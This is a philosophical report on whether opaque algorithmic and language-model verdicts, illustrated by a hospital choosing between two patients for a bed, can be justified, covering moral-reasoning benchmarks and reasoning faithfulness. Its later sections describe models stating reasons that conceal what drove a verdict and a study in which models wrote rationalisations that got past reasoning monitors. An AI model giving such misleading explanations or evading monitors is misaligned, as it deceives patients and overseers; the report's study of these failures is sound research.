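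Premise 2 is too strong. Suppose the system receives only three entries for each patient, all plainly relevant, such as chance of survival, hours waited and whether another bed would do. The doctor then has good grounds for thinking that the ranking rests on relevant features, even if nobody can say how the network combines them. (She does not have good grounds for thinking that it combines them well.) If the records contain more, she might rely on tests in which engineers swapped the insurance entries, postcodes and names of several thousand pairs of patients. Such tests cover only the irrelevant features that somebody thought of, so they give her less assurance, but still some. Premise 2 is most plausible when the system receives the whole file, including the free-text notes, and nobody has tested it.

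The hospital largely controls how often a verdict's grounds are hidden. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that decision-makers control the degree of technical opacity because they choose the algorithm. It also notes that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that disclosing a system's objectives or training data can help outsiders scrutinise even an inscrutable model. These points weaken the claim that hidden grounds are unavoidable, and make it harder to excuse a hospital that accepted them.

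The inference to step 3 depends on how the doctor uses the system. If she reads both files, forms a view and then checks it against the ranking, she has considered Ana, whatever the system's grounds were. If she would have followed the ranking regardless, reading the files does not count as considering Ana. Step 3 also implies that she can fail in her duty even when the ranking rests on exactly the right feature. Suppose the hospital has the prognosis model but nobody there knows which feature it follows. A doctor who follows its ranking has no grounds for thinking that the feature is the right one. Similarly, if a cook knows that a guest is allergic to nuts and serves him a shop-bought cake without reading the label, the guest can object to the risk even if the cake contained no nuts and did him no harm. Ana seems to have the same objection, though this is a smaller wrong than denying her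 a bed because she is uninsured.

According to Premise 4, the failure is only a weighty reason against relying on the system, so other reasons can outweigh it. If the system would save ten more lives a year than the doctors' own rankings, most people would probably rather be patients at the hospital that uses it, even if they received somewhat less consideration there. If a short published rule would save nine of those ten, the case for using a system with hidden grounds looks much weaker.

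The argument concerns both basis and warrant, because it requires the doctor to decide for good reasons and to have grounds for thinking she is doing so. If she doesn't meet this requirement, the hospital will also find it hard to answer the family, since it can't tell them what it considered about Ana. The argument doesn't challenge the support for the decision, since Ben's claim to the bed is the same whether or not anyone gave Ana due consideration.

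Vaassen argues that an opaque system can also be bad for people even when it is reliable and unbiased. He imagines that every application for a government job goes through a single algorithm, which selects candidates better than anything else available. If applicants can't find out what counts, they can't prepare, and he thinks this undermines their ability to shape their own lives. This matters less for an intensive-care bed, since nobody plans to need one, but it would matter a good deal to someone on a transplant list who might have given up drinking if they had known it counted.

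### Finding the reasons independently

Perhaps the hospital doesn't need to know the system's grounds, because it can find its own good reasons for the ranking. Babic and colleagues argue more generally that the people affected by a decision need reasons that favour it, whether or not those reasons produced it, and that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. In one of their examples, an automated system puts a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, the hospital would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival with those of other patients, and would rule out considerations such as race and religion. It could do all this without looking inside the system. Babic and colleagues think people should do this reasoning themselves, because facts about what people prefer can't settle which ethical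 principle to adopt.

The same method can also show that a ranking is very hard to justify. Suppose the queue consists of 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, followed by 50 black patients in their twenties, all in good health, and Tom is a black patient in 57th place. One can see the problem without understanding the system. Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a system is not enough for trusting it. They imagine a rule for allocating organs that is transparent and otherwise fair but lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars, so anyone who understood it would trust it less.

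Muralidharan and Savulescu describe a case in which knowing the system's real grounds would mislead people. Dave has late-stage cancer, and chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would spoil his enjoyment of food. He comes from a culture in which eating together is central, and he sees little point in living without it. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. His doctor had been inclined to recommend chemotherapy because she overlooked how much food matters to him. If someone points this out, she can see that palliative care is right for him, but if she learns only that his ethnicity affected the recommendation, she may reject good advice.

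In Dave's case the method works. The recommendation has support, and the doctor gains warrant and can give Dave reasons he can dispute. But as Muralidharan and Savulescu themselves point out, the method has trouble when the system treats similar people differently and a decent reason is available for each verdict. Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680, is refused a loan because his score is below 720. For similar white applicants, the bank's threshold is typically 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everybody, so a banker who sees one application at a time will agree with every decision.

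Hospitals can have the same problem because they can cite more than one good reason for a choice. Suppose that on Monday the insured patient has a 60 per cent chance of survival, and the uninsured patient has a 50 per cent chance but has waited six hours longer. The system picks the insured patient, and the hospital cites the better chance. On Tuesday the insured patient has the lower chance and the longer wait. The system picks the insured patient again, and the hospital cites the wait. Either reason is acceptable, but switching between them hides a preference for insured patients.

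Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that the bank should regularly check whether its stated justifications are consistent with one another, which it can do without studying the algorithm's internal workings. This is a good remedy, but it depends on finding out, at least roughly, what the verdicts rested on. If the bank finds in an audit that it refuses black applicants below 720 and similar white applicants only below 660, it has learned by comparing verdicts that race, or something closely tied to it, is affecting the decisions.

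An example from Babic and colleagues suggests the same. During a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, then finds that it is refusing black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be defensible if the white patients really were sicker, but it may not be if sickness was harder to detect in the black patients. To tell which happened, the hospital has to learn what its measure of sickness was responding to.

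The objection therefore succeeds when people decide for their own reasons. Their decisions can have all four properties even if the system's ranking lacks a basis. The test is whether the staff would sometimes reject the ranking. In the insurance example, a doctor who really compared prognoses would overrule the model in 40 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who found a reason to agree with it all 1,000 times would be rationalizing, and her own decisions would lack a basis too.

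### Robbins and his catch

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation belongs to a decision, and not to whoever or whatever makes it. If his daughter hits her brother, he wants her to explain herself. If she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, he doesn't mind. In the same way, a bank's system may freeze a credit card on suspicion of fraud without giving reasons, because the customer can confirm the payment. Robbins also describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. According to the figures he gives, it is right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He thinks people should judge it by its accuracy. (He does acknowledge a worry that operators may stop listening for heart attacks that the program misses.)

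Robbins doesn't think that only the result matters. He imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look balanced. The move may turn out to be the best one available, but nobody should ask for his advice on the next one. He also says that if an algorithm labels a man dangerous because of his race, that explanation doesn't justify the label, even if the man is dangerous. So when a decision needs an explanation, Robbins wants to know the considerations that led to it. By his argument, we don't need to know the basis for a fraud alert, but we do need to know the basis for the decision about Ana's bed. He concludes that people should not use machine learning for decisions of that kind.

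His other argument is the "catch" in the title. A person can check an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But then she could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. He concludes that explainable machine learning is useless for the decisions that need explaining.

Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations should count without knowing how much. A law school might agree to select applicants only on college grades and an admissions test, and let a program learn the best combination from past students. The reply is correct, but it doesn't help opaque systems much. When there are only two considerations, learning how much each should count can be a matter of fitting two numbers:

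*score* = *a* × *chance of survival (in percentage points)* + *b* × *hours waited*

If fitting this formula to the committee's rankings gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, then ten percentage points count for as much as five hours. The committee can see this, decide that waiting counts for too much, and lower *b*. The law school's program learns from examples, but the grounds for its verdicts needn't be hidden.

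A better reply is that checking an explanation takes less knowledge than Robbins assumes. Ana's family can see that insurance shouldn't count, although they couldn't list everything that should. People can therefore use an explanation to reject some verdicts without the complete list of acceptable considerations that an ordinary program would need. Robbins would say that once a system reveals a new acceptable consideration, people can add it to the program. That works for eye colour, but it is harder when people can recognise a consideration without being able to define it. Robbins himself says that doctors find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like.

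Neither of his arguments excuses Ana's hospital. When a decision needs explaining, a good accuracy score does not answer the complaints about basis and answerability, though it may be all the justification a fraud alert needs.

### Are there any reasons to find?

Taylor has a more basic doubt, that people who demand the system's reasons may be asking for something that doesn't exist. She says that when they look for reasons, they end up searching the decisions of the engineer, the organisation or even society. If a ranking system has no reasons, people who don't know what its rankings were based on aren't missing any.

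But systems that nobody calls opaque, such as a two-feature formula printed in a newspaper, have no reasons of their own either. So if a basis requires reasons in the full sense in which a juror has them, every automated verdict lacks one, whether or not its grounds are hidden. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* suggests distinguishing the cases on the ground that a black box's deliberations arguably can't constitute reasons because people can't follow or evaluate them. That seems to confuse having reasons with being able to show them, since the judge's reasons were still reasons while her file was sealed.

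Taylor's doubt does not undermine the weaker sense of basis, which requires only that the facts that made the difference also support the verdict. The prognosis model's ranking of Ben meets this requirement and the insurance model's does not. However, Taylor doubts that engineers can reliably find out what made the difference in complex systems, and the network with three counts shows why this can be difficult.

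Her proposal to judge systems by their outcomes works quite well on the insurance model. An auditor who picked out the 40 cases in which the uninsured patient had the better prognosis would find that the model had decided all of them wrongly. The auditor could condemn the model without a theory of machine reasons, but would need to have thought of insurance and to have a record of each patient's prognosis to compare with the rankings.

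The hospital is still answerable too, because the family's question was always directed at it. Taylor observes that if a secretive company opened up its procedures, people could again reasonably ask it for its reasons. The hospital can explain why it bought the system, what it tested and why it followed the ranking that night. The family can object to any of this, though they still won't learn what led the system to rank Ben ahead of Ana.

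### Does a good verdict need a principle?

The original complaint against Delphi was that nobody could trace its verdicts to a principle. Moral *particularists* think this is no defect in a judge, and so presumably not in a machine. The best-known particularist, Jonathan Dancy, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that moral judgment doesn't depend on a supply of general principles, mainly because a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In one of his examples, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it stops being one if I find out that you stole the book from the library.

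Dancy suggested that neural networks might help to show how people learn moral judgment without principles. Marcello Guarini explored this in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), using a network that learned to classify moral cases. He concluded that some classification may be possible without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify cases when they change their minds. This is some evidence against particularism, though training a small network is very different from a person's moral education.

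Another objection to particularism, which Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made in 2000, is that if right actions had no pattern in common, nobody could learn from examples how to apply the word "right" to a new case. Delphi agreed with crowdworkers about situations it had not seen, which suggests that the crowdworkers' judgments do follow a pattern. Particularists can accept this, as long as nobody could write the pattern down as a set of principles.

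If the particularists are right, a verdict doesn't need a principle behind it, and learned verdicts are no worse for lacking one. But particularism doesn't excuse hidden grounds. Someone who refuses to return the book because you stole it doesn't need a general theory of borrowing, but she does need a reason in this case, and she can tell you what it is. The insurance model's verdict has no such reason behind it, and particularism gives no grounds for thinking otherwise. So the complaints about basis and answerability are as strong as before.

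If anything, particularism makes warrant harder to get. Brad Hooker objected in 2000 that people would find it hard to trust a particularist because they couldn't predict what she would do. Similarly, if a feature's importance can change from case to case, a system's good behaviour on 3,000 test pairs is weaker evidence of how it will behave on the next one.

Even a clear rule like "ignore insurance" might have exceptions. Suppose another hospital nearby has a free bed, and Ben's insurer will pay to move him there, while Ana has nowhere else to go. Then Ben's insurance is a good reason to give this bed to Ana. A test showing that insurance affected the ranking would not by itself reveal a fault, because insurance might have favored the right patient for the right reason. To find out, the hospital would have to know how insurance affected the choice between Ana and Ben that night.

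## Reasons that a system states for itself

A general language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, would give the hospital an explanation immediately. Suppose the hospital retires its ranking system, gives such a model both patients' files, and asks who should have the bed and why. The model puts Ben first and writes that he has an 80 per cent chance of surviving with the bed and Ana a 20 per cent chance, and that so large a difference outweighs her longer wait. It doesn't mention insurance. The explanation is short, Ana's family can understand every word, and nobody is withholding anything.

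How much of the opacity this removes depends on three questions:

- *Are the stated reasons good?* The figures may be wrong, or may matter less than the explanation implies.
- *Did they produce the verdict?* The insurance model described earlier would also have put Ben first, and someone could have attached the same explanation to its ranking.
- *Would the verdict change if they did?* If Ana had had the 80 per cent chance and Ben the 20, the model should have put her first.

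Changing the facts is the best available way to test whether they produced the verdict, but it can miss a cause, as it did with the network that counted three features.

It also matters when the model writes its reasons. A language model produces text in short pieces and computes each piece from all the text before it, so it computes the verdict partly from any reasoning it has already written. A justification written after the verdict cannot affect it, but can still be accurate, because the facts it names may have determined the verdict while the model was processing the files. For the verdict to have a basis, those facts must have made the difference, but the written justification need not have affected it.

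### Performance and competence

In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguished moral *performance* from moral *competence*. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026). In this report's terms, a system that performs well gives verdicts that have support, and a competent one gives verdicts that also have a basis.

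The distinction between competence and performance comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it on a particular occasion. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, people often explain a person's performance by her competence. If a colleague gives sensible moral advice year after year, we infer that she can tell what matters. The inference is weaker for a language model, because its training text contains the standard moral dilemmas and a lot of commentary on them. An evaluator who sees a good answer can't easily tell whether the model worked through the moral problem or reproduced a pattern from its training data, a difficulty that Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*.

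Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this to a machine that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce their common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. The same objection applies to Delphi's score, which measures agreement with crowdworkers.

Reading the answers more closely doesn't help much. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications of moral choices and guessed whether a person or one of two GPT-3.5 models had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. Both models are long out of date.

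Haas and colleagues recommend tests designed to make a facsimile fail. The questions should be new, and evaluators should vary them in ways that matter morally and in ways that don't. For example, a competent system should judge that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and its verdict shouldn't depend on whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. Evaluators should also vary the format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a brief reply instead of a choice from a list. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might.

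### Scoring the reasons

Most tests of a model's moral reasoning ask only whether the reasons are good. The most ambitious is *MoReBench* (2025), for which Yu Ying Chiu, Michael Lee and colleagues recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. These experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. A language model then judges which criteria a response meets. In effect, the score is the share of the total weight that the response gets right:

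*score* = (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose an explanation of the ranking of Ana and Ben earns 3 points for comparing their chances of survival, 2 for considering how long each has waited, 1 for saying what care the other patient will get and 3 for not treating insurance as a reason. The explanation the hospital received does all of these except say what care the other patient will get, so it scores 8 out of 9, or 89 per cent. It would score the same even if the system had ranked the patients by insurance, because the judge sees only the text.

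Chiu and colleagues checked that the criteria didn't favour one side of a dilemma. They had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 on average. This is good design, but it limits what a high score can show. If a skilled writer can argue equally well for either verdict, a good argument for giving Ben the bed is weak evidence that he should get it.

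Models did less well than one might expect, and their results on mathematics and science tests didn't predict how they would do. In a later scoring of 13 models, the results ran from 63 to 75 out of 100. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these figures understate what the models can do. (Lazar, whose argument about publicity came up earlier, also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, so this isn't a quarrel between rival camps.) They make three points:

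- Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write criteria but asked models to write essays. When Zhu and Lazar gave three leading models the experts' task, the models' lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the experts had listed, while their essays had scored only 68 to 72.
- The models also listed things the experts had left out. In 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only an expert had made.
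- Many of the experts' criteria were too specific. Some bundled two demands together, and others added a word such as "honestly" that made them harder to meet. After Zhu and Lazar had 44 per cent of the criteria rewritten in more general terms, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The first point is persuasive. A writer may leave a consideration out of an essay because they judged it minor, and nobody has shown how human essays would compare with the models' under the same marking.

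The other two are weaker. Of the points that only models made, 2,559 concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some of this advice may not count as moral considerations. Without that category, the models' advantage falls from 2.3:1 to about 1.6:1. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes to the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models being scored. More general criteria are also easier to satisfy. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but the test may have become too easy to distinguish good reasoning from passable reasoning.

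They don't claim to have shown that the models reach their verdicts for the right sort of reasons. If they are right, a current model can usually list what matters in a clearly described dilemma, and a hospital could use such a list to check whether its doctors had overlooked something.

### Finding what matters in a full file

The files on Ana and Ben contain meal preferences, old addresses and notes from a dozen nurses. Unlike someone reading a clearly described dilemma, whoever compares them has to find the few facts that matter. Kilov and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference.

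In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 published moral scenarios. Each respondent picked out the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. The researchers kept the best human answer to each scenario. They then showed pairs of answers to 590 other people, who chose the better one on each of these five skills.

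From such choices, a standard statistical model estimates a strength β for each source of answers, so that the chance of *i* being preferred to *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

GPT-4o had a strength of 0.33 at picking out relevant features, with the human answers set at zero, so people preferred its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. Four of the six models did significantly better than the human answers on this skill, and no model did significantly worse on any skill.

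In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Several of the models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at finding the relevant ones. The researchers conclude that published scenarios make the models look more capable than they are, because whoever wrote the scenarios had already picked out the relevant features.

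The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may sort better, but it isn't clear that the problem has gone away. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which emotional details with no moral relevance shifted models' judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. If such a detail in a nurse's note changes the ranking of Ana and Ben, the explanation may still mention only their chances of survival.

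### Challenging each step of the argument

A list of criteria can't follow up a weak answer, but a questioner can. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, a study from September, use a theory of argument that the philosopher Douglas Walton developed with two colleagues. It sorts everyday arguments into patterns, such as argument from analogy or from consequences, and attaches to each pattern the questions that could defeat it. Anyone who argues from consequences, for example, can expect to be asked how likely those consequences are. The test has four steps:

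1. A model reads a dilemma and gives its reasoning, a verdict and a justification.
2. A second model identifies the pattern of argument and fits the standard questions to the case.
3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models mark the answers on whether the claims are believable, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether together they give enough reason to accept it.

Nine models were tested this way on 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer. The judges recorded a failure on at least one criterion in 18.2 per cent of the 6,778 assessments. The rate was 1.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, 50.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 54.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two judges were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, and they failed Claude's answers on giving sufficient reason at essentially the same rate.

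Models mostly failed by weakening their claims when questioned. They contradicted themselves in only about 2 per cent of the assessments. Henselmans and colleagues admit that their marking can't distinguish justified qualifications from evasive ones. This matters for the hospital because if Ana's family raise a good objection, the right response is to qualify the claim.

Henselmans and colleagues reason that a facsimile should fail once someone challenges the particular steps of its argument. They reject the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis for this set of dilemmas because most of the models held up. This is fair for one kind of facsimile, a model that can recite an argument but can't answer questions about it. It doesn't apply to a model that argues well for verdicts it reached in some other way. For example, if someone gave GPT-5.4 the insurance model's ranking and asked for a defence,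 the defence would probably be excellent, and it would concern Ben's chance of survival.

### Do the reasons fit the choice?

A system's justification can also fail to match its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in 13 models, using six classic dilemmas. In one, Heinz must decide whether to save his dying wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. They sorted more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest in the two lowest stages, from social expectations and rules in the middle two, and from abstract principles in the top two.

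The models' reasons fell into the top two stages 86 per cent of the time, against about 20 per cent for human adults. Model size and prompt wording made little difference. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit a lower stage, which the researchers call *moral decoupling*. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches models the vocabulary of mature moral judgment without the thinking behind it, and they call this *moral ventriloquism*.

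The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the name suggests. For most models, reasons and choices were broadly aligned. The measure is also questionable, because Kohlberg graded people's reasons and not their choices. One person may steal the drug because a life matters more than property, and another because he would be lonely without his wife. Stealing the drug has no stage of its own, so it's unclear when a choice counts as too low for the reasons given. Kasat and colleagues also note that the top stages describe much the same language that companies train their models to use. High scores may therefore show only that the training worked. They also accept that their study can't prove what causes the pattern.

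A simpler test would make decoupling easier to establish. If a model writes that the patient with the better chance should have the bed and then gives it to the other patient, we can see that something is wrong without a theory of moral development.

### Does the verdict move when it should?

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), the companion to the study of challenged arguments, examines only what models do, not the reasons they state. It puts nine models in charge of simulated tasks. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the leak spread.

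The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording. They also raised the stakes in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and ran each combination 100 times. They didn't say which choice was right. They asked instead whether a model's choices formed a coherent policy, which has to meet four conditions:

- Rewording the scenario should leave the choice alone.
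- As the stakes rise, a model may start to intervene at some level, but it shouldn't intervene at the second, wait at the third and intervene again at the fourth.
- In any one situation, it should choose the same way nearly every time.
- When everyone concerned prefers one option and the rules allow it, the model should take that option.

No model met these conditions in all three scenarios. In the worst case, rewording alone moved a model from almost never taking the action to taking it in almost every run, a change of 99 percentage points. The set of scenarios was small, and a typical shift will be smaller. But as Henselmans and colleagues point out, the finding is in tension with the previous study. A model that can defend a verdict may still reach a different one when the scenario is reworded.

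People who rely on a model's explanations can be misled when its judgments depend on how a question is worded. Suppose the model puts Ben first when the doctor writes "Which patient should have the bed?" and Ana first when she writes "Who gets the bed?" Each time, it could give a good explanation that cites true facts about the patients but doesn't mention the wording, which made the difference.

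### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Because this text comes first, it seems more likely than a justification added afterwards to show how the model reached its verdict, and researchers have tested whether it does.

One way to test a system's stated reasons is to add something to the request that ought not to matter. Engineers at a hospital might add a line saying that the chief of medicine expects Ben to get the bed. If the model's ranking then switches from Ana to Ben, the line caused the change, and the engineers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Henselmans and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models gave reasoning that supported answers caused by such planted biases, without revealing the bias. They also cite an experiment from the same year in which the reasoning of more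 capable models was a less faithful guide to how they reached their answers.

Those studies used models without special training to reason at length. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended the finding to models with that training. According to Kasat and colleagues' summary, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers.

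Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning that models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. Depending on the model, the two followed the same pattern of argument in only 58 to 80 per cent of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications (16 per cent against 8), and the researchers suggest that such arguments are easier to defend in a short answer. Some of the difference between reasoning and justification may be noise, since a single model did all the sorting and several of the patterns are similar. The researchers also found that models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, which are what a family would normally see.

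The family may not be able to see the system's written reasoning. OpenAI returns GPT-5.4's reasoning in encrypted form, so Henselmans and colleagues couldn't score it. Other companies release only a summary, and researchers have found that summaries can misrepresent the full reasoning. The companies could end this secrecy. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become a weaker guide to what its newest model does, and disclosure would not solve that problem.

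Researchers can study the network directly instead of relying on the reasons a system states. Henselmans and colleagues say that these methods can trace some causes inside smaller models but can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on considerations that matter morally.

Written reasoning can still help explain a model's answer. On problems that take many steps, a model often can't reach the answer without writing the steps down, and then the answer must depend partly on the text. But choosing between two patients seldom takes many steps. A model can choose Ben from the files alone, so the reasons it writes down may differ from the ones that led to its choice.

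### Concealment without a secret-keeper

Suppose the model's ranking was based on insurance, but its explanation cites survival. The true grounds are hidden, but not by any of the three forms of opacity on Burrell's list. This isn't secrecy, because neither the firm nor the hospital is knowingly withholding the grounds. Nor is it technical illiteracy, since an expert who read the explanation would be misled just as the family are.

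The false explanation about Ben doesn't fit under the opacity that Burrell attributes to the character and scale of machine learning, even though the weights still determine the ranking and nobody can read them. Burrell was describing workings that make no sense to people because they don't resemble human reasoning, and the explanation about Ben does make sense. A family who receive 11 billion unreadable numbers at least know that they haven't been told why Ana lost, whereas a family with a false explanation think they have been.

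Ordinary training could produce this concealment without the machine intending to hide anything. When people compare answers and reward the ones they like, they judge the text. An answer that cites insurance gets a low rating, and one that cites survival gets a high rating. This teaches a model not to mention insurance. It also discourages ranking by insurance, but only when the raters can tell that the ranking is wrong, which they can't do when the insured patient also has the better prognosis.

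Something closer to deliberate deception is also possible. Henselmans and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models that researchers had trained to behave harmfully in one narrow area. These models sometimes wrote open plans to deceive and sometimes harmless-sounding rationalisations that got past people monitoring their reasoning. Philosophers can dispute whether such a model intends to deceive, but the practical worry for an engineer is that errors in its stated reasons will not be random. Random errors would sometimes name an embarrassing factor by mistake, whereas a report shaped by what readers approve of will leave out the factors they most need to know about.

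Concealment weakens warrant more than a refusal to explain does. A doctor knows to look for other evidence when a firm won't explain its ranking, but she may stop looking if she has a sensible explanation.

### What the explanation does for Ana's family

The hospital can test its three sentences about Ben. Engineers swap the two patients' chances of survival, change nothing else in the files, and run the model again. Ana now has both the better chance and the longer wait.

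| New ranking | New stated reason | What the engineers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ana first | Her better chance of survival | The ranking depends on survival, as the explanation implied |
| Ben first | He will need the bed for less time | Survival didn't settle it, and the first explanation left something out |
| Ben first | His better chance of survival | The explanation is false, whatever produced the ranking |

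Because the wording of a request can matter so much, the engineers should repeat the test with several wordings and also swap the insurance entries. If Ana comes first whenever she has the better chance, and insurance never makes a difference, the hospital has decent evidence that its ranking had a basis. That evidence comes from the swaps, though, and the engineers could have got it from a system that gave no explanation. The explanation gave them a definite claim to test, and without one they would have had to guess which features to vary.

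Even if the hospital doesn't run the test, the explanation may help it defend the decision. If the doctor checks the two figures against the files and finds them right, and if a much better chance of surviving should outweigh a few hours' wait, then giving Ben the bed has support. The explanation helped the doctor find that support but didn't create it. The decision can also be answerable, because the family know which facts the hospital relies on and can dispute Ana's 20 per cent or argue that waiting should count for more.

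A defender of such systems may say that no one could reasonably want more than this. The family have a true and relevant reason and a chance to rebut it, and whether the same facts affected the network's output is a question for engineers. The defender may add that people also invent reasons for their decisions.

For a single decision, this is nearly right, provided that someone at the hospital is prepared to change the decision when the stated reason fails. Suppose the family prove that the laboratory mixed up two samples and that Ana's chance was really 85 per cent. The hospital corrects the file and runs the model again, and the model still puts Ben first, this time because he will need the bed for less time. If the hospital accepts that, the decision is not answerable, because the family can contest only the explanation and the system can always write another. Someone who is prepared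 to change the decision will have to treat the stated reason as her own, and then the decision has a basis in her judgment, whatever produced the model's ranking.

The condition is hard to meet because the doctor may simply defer to the model, as many participants in the Kent studies seemed to do. One precaution is to ask the model for the strongest case for Ana before the doctor reads its case for Ben. If she finds both convincing, she will know that she can't decide by the quality of the writing and will have to go back to the files.

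Good explanations are not enough across many decisions, even when each one is true, because a model can switch between respectable reasons, as the hospital could when it supplied the reasons itself. A model that followed insurance in the 1,000 cases described earlier could truthfully cite prognosis in 960 of them but would need another reason for the other 40.

An auditor could find this out because the model outputs reasons for its judgments. She could take the 960 explanations that cite prognosis, expect the same standard to apply to the other 40 cases, and ask why it never did. She needs all the explanations to do this, but Ana's family have only one.

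## Human judgment as a comparison

A defender of a machine's explanations can point out that people also invent reasons for their decisions. Suppose the ethics committee itself had put Ben first, and its members could trace their verdict to its causes no better than the engineers could trace the network's. Most of us would still think that a careful committee can make a justified decision. The *parity objection* generalises from this:

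1. People often cannot inspect the sources of their moral judgments.
2. Many of those judgments are justified all the same.
3. So a judgment can be justified although nobody can inspect its sources.
4. So opacity cannot be what makes a machine's verdict unjustifiable.

Step 3 follows from the two premises, but step 4 goes further. Human judgment may have something that makes up for its opacity and that machines lack, just as a pilot with good instruments can land safely in fog that might endanger a pilot without them. A critic could also reject premise 2 and conclude that fewer human judgments are justified than we thought. Either way, it matters how opaque people are.

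### Stockings and detergent

The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. In a similar study with four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to choose those on the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

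In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did a word association task in which they named, for example, a detergent. Learning the related pairs doubled the rate at which they gave the expected words, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they gave those answers, they said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could remember the pairs.

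People also reported influences that weren't there. Some students read a passage from a John Updike novel that described a baby's messy crib, and 86 per cent of them said the description had increased the passage's emotional impact. Students whose copy left out the description were just as moved, and they too predicted that it would have added to the impact. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their own choices as an outsider would, using common beliefs about what causes what, and are right when those beliefs happen to be right.

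The studies are weaker than their fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also admit that the factor they varied may not have been the most important one, so a student who said she liked the Tide box may have been partly right. Critics soon objected that several of the group's studies used unsuitable statistical tests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision, while introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings for sheerness without knowing that their position made one pair seem sheerer. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with basis, which depends on what made the difference.

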